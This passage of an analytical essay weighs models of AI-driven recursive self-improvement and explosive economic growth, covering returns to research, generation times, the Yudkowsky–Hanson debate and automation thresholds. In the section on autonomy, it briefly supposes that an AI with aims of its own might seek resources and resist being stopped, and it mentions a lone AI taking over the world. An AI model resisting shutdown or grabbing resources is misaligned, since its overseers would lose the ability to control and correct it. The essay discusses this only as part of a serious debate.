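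The ceiling on useful researchers can rise as coordination tools and chips improve. If a 1% improvement in software raises this ceiling by m%, the growth exponent becomes 1 + mλ − β when the ceiling binds. With Chan and colleagues' central values, progress still accelerates if m is above 0.72. Growth is exponential if m is exactly 0.72, and its percentage rate declines over time if m is lower. Nobody has measured anything like m. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents stop helping.

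In the model of Li and colleagues, if a company moves a fixed half of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety, the model still reaches infinity, but the wait is about 2.6 times as long. To turn the explosion into steady exponential growth, the company has to keep raising the share it moves, to 47% by the time software is ten times better than today and 85% by the time it is a thousand times better.

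### More researchers or better ones?

Counting researchers also treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Tadepalli points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative model divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

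Research tasks are complements, so the ones that only people can do limit total output. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks could raise research output only about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. Efficiency gains alone therefore reach a limit. Capability gains alone also fail, because they spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Full automation isn't necessary if the human share of the work keeps shrinking quickly.

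Each condition has its own returns ratio, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the work AI systems do per unit of computing power grows about 2.5-fold each year, while the research workforce at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given the range of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that still needs people. Excluding the progress that came from more computing power, the capability ratio is 3.45.

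Both figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. That share depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

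The capability figure depends on whether METR's 96 tasks resemble real AI research. The model covers the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips their experiments need, so a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop an explosion even if both ratios were above 1.

### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease:

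R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a 1% gain could make research 2% more productive, but only 60% of that benefit survives, and further progress becomes 1% harder. R is then 1.2, and small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. If R is below 1, they die away. With full automation and no losses, R equals the returns ratio r.

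The threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence. R could be above 1 even if people did much of the research, as long as they tested and used AI's contributions efficiently. Fast progress doesn't prove that R is above 1, because more money and chips can speed up research without changing how strongly its results feed back into further research.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain an explosion alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Estimates for a single company could therefore miss an explosion across the industry.

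R can't stay above 1 indefinitely if software has a limit, because progress gets harder as software approaches it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes this slowdown in its model. The limit might apply only to one approach, such as neural networks trained on existing data, and a new approach could raise it. So an explosion could end well below the highest physically possible level of intelligence.

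### Why the time around the loop matters

All the dates of infinity so far assume that software improvements enlarge the research workforce at once. In practice, developers have to test an idea, train a system with it and deploy that system, so progress comes in steps that each take one generation time.

Suppose every step takes three months and adds A² to A. In continuous form, this rule has a growth exponent of 2 and reaches infinity at a finite date. In steps, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over 15 months. During the last step, A doubles about every eight days on average, and doublings keep getting faster after that. Yet A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of steps have occurred and each added a finite amount.

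Ord proves exactly when a stepwise process reaches infinity at a finite date. It must meet two conditions:

- The times taken by all the steps must add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- The gains from all the steps must add up to more than any limit. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

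If the first condition fails, only finitely many steps fit before any given date, and if the second fails, A stays below some fixed level however many steps there are. If both hold, infinitely many steps take place before a finite date, and A grows past every level.

Extra strength on one condition can't make up for failure on the other, as these examples show. Times are in months, and n is the number of the step:

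| Time for step n | What the step does | Total time for all steps | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Adds A² | Unlimited | No |
| 1/n | Multiplies A by 2^A | Unlimited | No |
| 1/n^1.01 | Adds 1/n | About 101 | Yes |
| 1/2^n | Adds 1 | 1 | Yes |

The gains in the second row are astronomically larger than those in the third, but the steps don't get shorter quickly enough to produce a singularity. A singularity therefore depends mainly on the generation time shrinking towards zero.

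The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. But if no doubling can take less than three months, speed is only 32 times its starting level after four years. From then on it grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still exponential.

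Ord expects a real explosion to follow a similar course. Growth would accelerate while automation shortened the generation time, then settle into a faster exponential once that time could fall no further, and level off as AI approached some limit. Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the instructions and tools around its own model. Ord expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly unless the model changes too, and better training methods take months.

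Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a fixed deployment delay. In their equation, the difficulty of research depends on today's software, but the size of the workforce depends on the software of, say, three months ago. The workforce for the next three months is therefore already set by past software and finite, so it can produce only a finite improvement. The same argument applies to every later three-month period, so A never reaches infinity, whatever r is.

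If r is above 1, growth is still superexponential. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had doubled 10 times would have doubled 20 times in total about six months later, and 40 times six months after that. The proof doesn't cover a system that also has some instantaneous feedback.

Given these two results, an r above 1 is not enough to infer that progress would become infinite at some date. But neither result implies that an explosion would be safe or slow. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would still take only a year.

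### Factories and firms

The same reasoning applies to loops made of machines. A firm that reinvests its profits must build a plant, make goods and sell them before it can invest the proceeds again. Chan and colleagues focus on software partly because better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Ord thinks that developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

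Generation time strongly affects the growth rate even without a singularity. A loop that gains 10% on each pass grows by 46% a year if a pass takes three months, but by only 3.2% a year if it takes three years. To match the faster loop, the three-year loop would have to triple its capital on every pass.

Land's circuit of commerce and industry could reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to build and use new equipment kept shrinking towards zero. Robots might cut construction times from years to months, and growth would accelerate as those times fell. Once they stopped falling, growth could still accelerate if each round of investment brought a larger percentage gain than the last, but the circuit could not reach infinity at a finite date.

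## Is a self-improving economy the same thing as a self-improving mind?

Machine tools make machine tools, and AI systems help write AI software. Land treats such loops as one process, but in a loose enough sense nearly every technology improves itself, as when blacksmiths used hammers to make better hammers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if "recursive self-improvement" only means that a technology contributes to its own improvement, it could apply to almost anything since the dawn of humanity.

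They propose a stricter test, self-sustaining acceleration, which requires AI progress to keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs. They estimate that AI doesn't pass yet. For AI to pass, each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. By a rough calculation, the effect has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be growing.

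A definition of self-improvement can also be too strict. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, discusses one that counts only increases in the complexity of an isolated program. Such complexity can grow no faster than the logarithm of time, but the proof of this limit does little to rule out an intelligence explosion, because a machine could invent powerful technologies without meeting the definition.

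### The brain that stayed the same

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks an economy and a self-improving AI differ in which part of the feedback loop improves. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), part of a blog debate with Robin Hanson, he separates the things a process improves from the machinery that does the improving. Natural selection produced cats, for example, but cats don't change how natural selection works. Only a few products of evolution, such as sexual reproduction, have changed evolution itself.

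People went from ploughs to computers using brains with the same main parts as those of the first farmers. Writing and science taught people to think better, but Yudkowsky considers their effect on the brain shallow. On this view, the Industrial Revolution improved tools and institutions but left engineers' brains unchanged. An AI that understood its own design could improve its own mind as well as its tools.

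How much this matters depends on what Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to obtain more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. The returns ratio r is a later attempt to measure part of this. Yudkowsky sketches three possibilities:

- In a fizzle, each gain takes exponentially more work than the last. If 1,000 units of work bring an improvement of 3 (the logarithm of 1,000), adding those 3 units to the work raises the improvement only to 3.001.
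- In combustion, AI gradually takes over more of the world's thinking, and the economy moves to a faster exponential. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- In an explosion, an AI makes large gains by rewriting its own software, without having to wait for new chip factories.

The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows why delays in a feedback loop matter. Each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction took two minutes to double because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without those delayed neutrons, each neutron would have produced only 0.9946 new ones, and the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky notes that if the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

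He expects an explosion partly because of evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he sees no sign that better brains became exponentially harder to produce. This evidence is weak because nobody can test those species on a common scale of intelligence, and because only a lineage whose brains kept improving could have produced people able to ask the question.

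The numbers for chess are firmer. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a desktop processor running at 2.4 billion, about a fifth of the speed. With a gap of 500 points, the weaker player should score about 5%, so better design more than made up for the slower hardware. But human programmers produced that design, and the estimated returns ratio for chess is below 1, so chess doesn't show that a program could keep up the improvement alone.

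Yudkowsky concludes that improving a mind's design is worth more than making it larger or faster, which is worth more than copying it, since no number of chimpanzees could replace an engineer. He complained that Hanson's forecasts, which assumed an economy of copied human minds, left out the most important gains. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he thinks it is negligible.

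In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky claimed that a capable process applied to itself should either flatline or explode, with almost no chance of progress at a human pace. The growth equation partly supports him. But growth with an exponent close to 1 can look steady for a very long time, and the exponent may change as bottlenecks appear.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson first tested Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes to the machinery that does the improving matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with events such as the start of human culture, followed by writing and science. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson argued that these predictions seem false. The last three strong transitions in his history of growth are humans, farming and industry, and writing has no growth mode of its own. Science fits Yudkowsky's theory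 better, since Hanson had himself suggested it as a possible seed of the industrial mode.

Yudkowsky answered that an invention can have enormous effects just by making many others possible. He said the speed of progress depends on how many good improvements are close at hand, how many resources go into the search for them, and how efficiently the search uses those resources. This is a sensible way to describe invention, but without measurements of these factors it can fit almost any history. When Hanson asked what data could support these abstractions, Yudkowsky said that he needed only rough predictions, such as whether a smooth transition was likely.

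The two also disagreed about how to forecast. Hanson favours the outside view, which predicts a new case from similar past ones. For example, people predict when they'll finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling last year's date than by planning this year's trips. Yudkowsky appeals to the Lucas critique, an economist's warning that a past pattern may break once its causes change. If human engineers double computing speeds every 18 months, engineers who think a million times faster should need less time. He also objects that people choose different past cases and get different answers. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the trend in computer chips, while Hanson extrapolated from the shifts to farming and industry.

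Hanson's second objection is about where improvement happens. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage that compares brains to cities and economies, as complex systems in which overall design matters less than having many details that work well. On this view, people outdid other primates mainly by sharing culture, which required only modest differences in their brains. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a related point, that most innovation consists of many small things with an occasional larger one.

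An economy accumulates small improvements well because firms can buy parts and ideas from one another. A single AI project would have to find improvements faster than everyone else combined, or depend on the rest of the world for them. *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's work, accepts that a promising project would attract more effort, but says that rivaling the whole world in producing what the project needs is far more ambitious.

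This objection applies to a lone machine taking over the world, which Hanson likened to a comic-book plot. It doesn't imply that growth would stay slow. In Hanson's own model of copied minds, the world economy doubles within months, and in the debate he accepted that an AI's design could affect its growth rate. He found it hardest to believe that a single AI could double its abilities in an hour, before rivals could react.

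Neither man's view has held up completely. Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too slow. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than efforts to copy brains, and that the researcher Paul Christiano has taken over arguing for gradual change. But the progress has come from several companies that buy chips from the same suppliers and build on one another's published methods. So far that resembles Hanson's trading economy more than a project that improves itself in isolation.

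### Civilizations and individuals

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar argument in a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, says the essay argues against the fear that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. *Until Its Time Comes* quotes Chiang as saying that recursive self-improvement takes place in human civilization as a whole, not in individuals.

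Chiang and Land therefore agree that a society can improve itself, but Land sees this as an intelligence explosion in progress, while Chiang sees it as a reason not to expect one from a computer. History supports Chiang to the extent that no inventor has ever worked without inherited knowledge and other people's tools.

The argument is weaker against a large population of AI systems. The 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues imagine could specialise, check one another's work and pass on what they learned. They would be more like a civilization than an individual, and they could also use their research to redesign themselves. Chiang's distinction doesn't settle how fast such a population could improve.

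### What would it mean for an economy to be intelligent?

Suppose an economy has ten factories making identical water pumps and builds ninety more. It now has ten times as much capital in pump-making and makes ten times as many pumps, if it has enough workers and materials. Whether the economy has become more intelligent depends on what "intelligent" means.

One candidate is problem-solving capacity. A researcher could list varied problems, such as designing a vaccine or a bridge, and count how many an economy can solve with a fixed budget. The new factories wouldn't change that number. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, a smarter AI is one that can do a wide range of mental tasks better "given fixed resources". By that standard extra capital can't count as extra intelligence, because the comparison holds resources constant. If the budget can grow with the economy, accumulation helps,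 since a rich country can afford laboratories that a poor one can't. But the gain comes from spending on research, and ninety pump factories contribute to it only through the income they earn.

Another candidate is how quickly an economy finds and keeps better designs. Search speeds vary enormously. By Yudkowsky's figures, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. For an economy, the obvious measure is the time between posing a problem and solving it.

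Copying a factory adds no new designs. Capital accumulation can pay for more researchers, but US productivity growth did not rise with research effort, perhaps because the problems got harder. A fair test of whether the search for new designs has sped up would compare how quickly an earlier and a later economy solve the same problem, but people in the later economy would already know the solutions to the earlier economy's problems.

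A third candidate is control over outcomes. Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, where optimisation means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high on some scale of preference. One could measure this control by the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one. Reaching an outcome in the top thousandth shows more control than reaching one in the top tenth.

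Chess outcomes have a built-in ranking, because winning is better than losing. An economy contains millions of people who want different things, so somebody has to choose how to measure its improvement. Accumulation automatically increases the amount of capital, so improvement by that measure is meaningless. If the measure is how well people get what they want, the results are mixed. Dams and hospitals give people more control over floods and disease, but the carbon dioxide from the same economic growth warms the climate, which hardly anyone intended.

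Land's claim that the loop increases intelligence is plausible for investment in research and education, but false for the pump factories. A reader of *Capitalism as Singularity* asked Vincent Lê why he used the word "intelligence", since trial and error can produce good designs without anything like a mind.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capabilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI could quickly get better at improving itself while remaining mediocre at most other work.

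### A process that nobody can stop, or one with aims?

"Autonomous" is as ambiguous as "intelligent". A process may be autonomous because nobody can stop it, like a glacier, or because it pursues its own aims, like a person. Runaway growth is different from both, since the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor was growing exponentially when the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

Yudkowsky uses the reactor to show how a process with aims would differ from one without them. If someone inserts a control rod into a pile of uranium bricks, the bricks don't push it back out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons. A rational agent facing an obstacle would look for a way around it. An observer can recognise such an agent without knowing its plans, just as a passenger who can't predict a friend's turns can still predict that the friend will reach the airport.

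Economies do seem to resist attempts to restrain them. If a government taxes or bans a profitable activity, firms may relocate it, disguise it or invent a substitute. But this doesn't require capital to have an aim of its own, because each firm is protecting its own profit and the activity survives as a by-product. People can also redirect the whole process. In 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars, and the car factories made tanks and aircraft until the war ended.

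The capital-feedback account's claim that the loop runs independently of human purposes requires only a process that nobody can stop. Competition could produce one as long as rivals can't agree to hold back, though Land's own example of China suggests that this condition doesn't always hold. The loop must have aims of its own only if the account's stronger claims are true, namely that it grows in order to grow and that people are its temporary hosts. None of the behaviour Land describes requires such aims.

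An AI system might really have aims. If the thesis of instrumental convergence is right, it would seek resources whatever those aims were, and it might resist attempts to stop it. Yudkowsky accepts the thesis, but he treats what an AI would pursue as a separate question from how fast it could improve. An intelligence explosion could begin even if people chose every goal and approved every step, provided the returns were high enough.

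## What happens when machines replace labour in the loop?

Since the demographic transition, higher output has paid for more machines but has not produced more people to run them, so adding machines has had diminishing returns. If machines could do the workers' jobs, higher output could pay for more labour too. Coefficient Giving describes the loop that would result, in which more ideas raise output, higher output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas.

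The capital-feedback account centres on reinvestment and the hyperbolic-growth account on the link from workers to ideas, while the intelligence-explosion account adds AI that does research. Economists have now combined these three elements in one model and calculated how much work machines would have to take over before growth ran away.

### Automation without an explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution. In their simplest model, production consists of many tasks, each done by either a machine or a person. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, output is AK^αL^(1−α), as in the Solow model, but α is now the share of tasks that machines do. When technology, A, improves at a rate of g a year, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−α).

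If g is 1%, growth is 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 3% when they do two-thirds and 10% when they do nine-tenths. Each step of automation raises growth to a new steady rate. But machines took over many tasks during the twentieth century, while growth and the capital share in the United States stayed roughly constant.

Aghion and colleagues explain this by lowering the elasticity below 1. They draw on the cost disease, the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, and people spend the savings on things that are still expensive to produce. Automation raises the capital share by giving machines more tasks, but falling prices for what machines make lower it. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the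 two effects can balance, and growth then stays steady even as automation approaches 100%. The same bottlenecks can prevent an explosion when machines take over research.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask what happens if AI can replace people across the whole economy. Investment can then increase labour as it does any other kind of capital. If output is then proportional to AK^b, where K is capital, including AI workers, and b measures the returns to it, growth is hyperbolic when b + λ/β is above 1. They take λ/β to be 0.32 for the US economy, from the published version of Bloom and colleagues' study, so b must exceed 0.68. If a second identical set of factories, robots and chips doubles output, b is 1, well above that threshold.

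They also show that growth could be very fast without any new ideas. Growth of more than 30% a year, which they call explosive, requires the hardware for one AI worker to cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They put this cost at about $15,000, based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% would be enough. But estimates of the brain's computation span several orders of magnitude, and at $150,000 per worker the economy would have to save everything it produced.

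Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### The condition for an explosion

Partial automation is harder to analyse, because AI may do most of the work in one field and little in another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several kinds of research that help one another and derive a condition for growth to explode:

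f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the fraction of the work people now do that AI takes over: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in research on all other technology. Each β measures how fast ideas get harder to find in that field, with λ normalised to 1. α is the capital share.

A simplified derivation shows where the terms come from. Let E be the amount of AI labour. It equals the quality of software times the quality of chips times the quantity of chips, and the quantity of chips rises in proportion to output. The number of people stays fixed. A 1% rise in E then has four effects in the long run:

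- In production, the total supply of labour rises by f_Y%. Once firms have added equipment to match, output rises by f_Y% too, and so does the quantity of chips.
- Software research effort rises by f_S%, which improves software by f_S/β_S%.
- Hardware research effort rises by f_H%, which improves chips by f_H/β_H%.
- Other technology improves by f_A/β_A%. As in the Solow model, firms respond by adding capital, so output and the quantity of chips rise by f_A/((1−α)β_A)%.

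All four effects increase E again. If they add up to more than 1%, each pass around the loop produces a larger increase than the one before. The software and hardware terms form a technological feedback loop, since better AI improves AI directly. The production term forms an economic feedback loop, and the last term depends on both better technology and the extra output it brings.

With β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and a capital share of one-third, the terms have very different weights:

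| Activity | Contribution if AI does all of it | Share AI must do to reach the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| Other research | 0.48 | Cannot reach it |

If AI does the same share of the work everywhere, the total is 7.48 times that share, so growth explodes once AI does a little over 13% of all tasks. Automating just over 20% of hardware research would also be enough on its own. Automating all software research would reach the threshold but not pass it, unless the returns ratio r is as high as the larger estimates suggest.

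Hardware matters most because its β is so low. Bloom and colleagues found the same value for computer chips. If chips became as hard to improve as software, with a β of 1, the share of tasks that must be automated would rise from 13% to 29%.

### Why factories alone aren't enough

Full automation of production, with no AI in research, gives a total of exactly 1. The output equation confirms this. When AI does all the work, output is AK^α(SHC)^(1−α), where S and H are the quality of software and chips and C is the quantity of chips. If technology stays the same, doubling equipment (K) and chips (C) doubles output. The economy can then invest twice as much, but its stocks of equipment and chips are also twice as large, so its percentage growth stays constant, as in the AK model.

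Human researchers could still improve the machines, which would slowly raise the growth rate. But a richer economy would not have more researchers, so growth in this model would not reach infinity at a finite date. Land's circuit of commerce and industry would grow exponentially and fast if it no longer needed workers, but it would run away only if machines also did the research. The same is true of the robot corn farms, which replant their surplus without improving how they farm.

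Fully automated software research is also on the boundary when β_S is 1, because a fixed stock of chips then gives steady exponential progress. More or better chips raise the rate of progress. A small amount of automation elsewhere can supply enough of them to turn steady growth into an explosion.

Davidson and colleagues simulate such a case, starting from recent trends in AI progress. They assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors. The sum in the condition is then 0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.02 = 1.32, and the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. The six-year figure depends on how fast AI is improving at the start, because the condition doesn't determine timing. A fixed minimum delay, such as the time needed to build a chip factory, would prevent growth from becoming infinite.

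### Factories that build factories

The production term can be large only if machines also do physical work. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how robots and factories might come to build more of themselves. Factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until together they could produce everything they contain, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

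Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers first, through cameras, headsets and constant advice. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold if workers became twice as productive, firms became three times as productive, and people who had lost office jobs doubled the manual workforce. These gains can happen only once, so further growth would require robots that replace the workers.

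One way to estimate how fast robots could multiply is to compare the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could reduce this to a year or less.

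Another way to estimate how fast robots could multiply is to ask how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night and earns $240,000 a year would do so in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only the use of existing factories. An economy that doubled its robots every five months would also have to build new factories within weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years before allowing for savings on human labour. They give their overall estimate as about a year in one place and "a few years" in another.

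Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses more detailed data. The US government's input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables record each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder adds the robots and chips that would replace workers, then uses von Neumann's method to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself with 2017 technology.

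| What the calculation assumes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output goes into more industry | About 1 year |
| The same, with delays for construction | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output goes to consumers | 20 months |
| Solar or nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | Nearer 2 years than 1 |

Today's economy grows much more slowly partly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes. There is little point in building more factories without workers to staff them. Binder's rates are also for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Starting from today's mix of shops, offices and consumer goods, he expects the first doubling of output to take several years.

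A world economy that doubled every year would grow about 25 times as fast as it has recently, but its growth would still be exponential. Binder's model assumes complete automation and no new technology, the case where the explosion condition gives exactly 1. The resulting growth resembles a new growth mode in Hanson's sense more than a singularity.

Growth would accelerate if robots became cheaper to make as their numbers rose. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from cost trends in other industries that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for their growth rate to double. This corresponds to a growth exponent between 1.2 and 2. In the middle case of three doublings, with an initial doubling time of one year, the formula gives an infinite number of robots after a little more than four years. But those cost trends reflect research as well as production experience,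 so building more robots might not be enough to continue them.

Robots are still far from multiplying this fast. The most recent doubling of the stock of industrial robots took six years. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* finds that production doubles about every three years on average across all types of robot. Makers of precision reducers, the gear units in robot joints, can supply enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is around 30 times current humanoid output, so the supply of reducers would begin to limit production after about five doublings.

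### Essential tasks that resist automation

The explosion condition assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1, so plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. This assumption matters a great deal when AI does only 13% of the tasks. With an elasticity of 1, a thousandfold increase in AI labour would multiply the total supply of labour by about 2.5. With an elasticity of 0.3, even an infinite increase would raise it by only 6%, unless people moved to the tasks that were holding up the rest.

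Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. They call tasks "weak links", because a production process with one slow step can't go faster than that step. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinitely good software production would add less than 1%. All the work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Infinite productivity there would raise GDP by 18% in Jones and Tonetti's calculation, though the formula gives nearer 19%. The gain would be 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, and unlimited with an elasticity of 1.

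These figures leave out what the displaced workers do next. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. If firms also doubled the equipment used in the other tasks, output would more than double.

Binder's reply to the weak-links argument relies on this movement of workers. If people were still needed for one task in 20, everyone could do that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This assumes people can learn the remaining jobs quickly, which may be reasonable for caring for the elderly but not for surgery.

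Jones and Tonetti's forecasts do let workers move, and growth still speeds up slowly because machines take over new tasks slowly. They consider two main cases:

| If machines everywhere improve as fast as | Growth in income per person | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| they have across US business since 1950 | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Growth approaches 19% a year over a very long time |
| they have in the computer industry | 9.6% a year by 2040 | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |

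Those figures come from a draft of March 2026. By July, growth in the faster case was put at 13% in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come sooner and expects growth of at least 30% by then. If 3% of tasks always needed people, growth in both cases would eventually fall to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. In the slower case, that bottleneck would make no visible difference for the first 75 years.

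Historical evidence suggests that productivity growth depends heavily on machines taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task, US business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth. However, they measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each period. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6.

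Both sides expect an explosion if machines take over everything that matters, and both accept that bottlenecks would slow growth until then. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks machines must take over the vast majority of the weak links before growth speeds up much. They therefore disagree about how long the last tasks will depend on humans. Past automation is a good guide to this if each job needs its own machinery, data and legal approval, but not if a single AI system can learn nearly any job.

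### Fine-tuned returns

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond argues that forecasts of explosive growth, like the AK model, depend on exact values that nobody can measure. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32 for the returns to research, but Hammond expects this value to fall towards zero as ideas run out, unless there is a major breakthrough.

This is a good objection to the production loop on its own, which sits exactly on the boundary, but it is weaker once research joins the loop, because the contributions add up. With production and all other research automated, the total is 1.48 even if software and hardware never improve. Land, minerals and other inputs that can't grow would have to account for more than 32% of output to bring the total below 1. Even if Hammond is right that the returns to research will vanish, an economy with no fixed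 inputs would still grow exponentially, perhaps by 100% a year.

He also doubts that increasing returns in one industry carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to find ever better ways of making pizza, but eventually people want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't help much with those. Separating software from hardware partly answers this objection, but the condition still groups medicine, farming and construction under "other technology", with a single β of 3.1.

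### Who would buy the output?

Hammond's other main objection is that production needs consumers. He argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, output would grow faster than consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's empty cities. He expects AI to bring a dramatic but temporary acceleration, and he struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting.

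For the first few doublings, unmet needs could absorb the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, or between three and four doublings. But the people who need the goods must be able to pay for them. If they have lost their jobs to robots, they would need a share of the income from the robots or support from governments.

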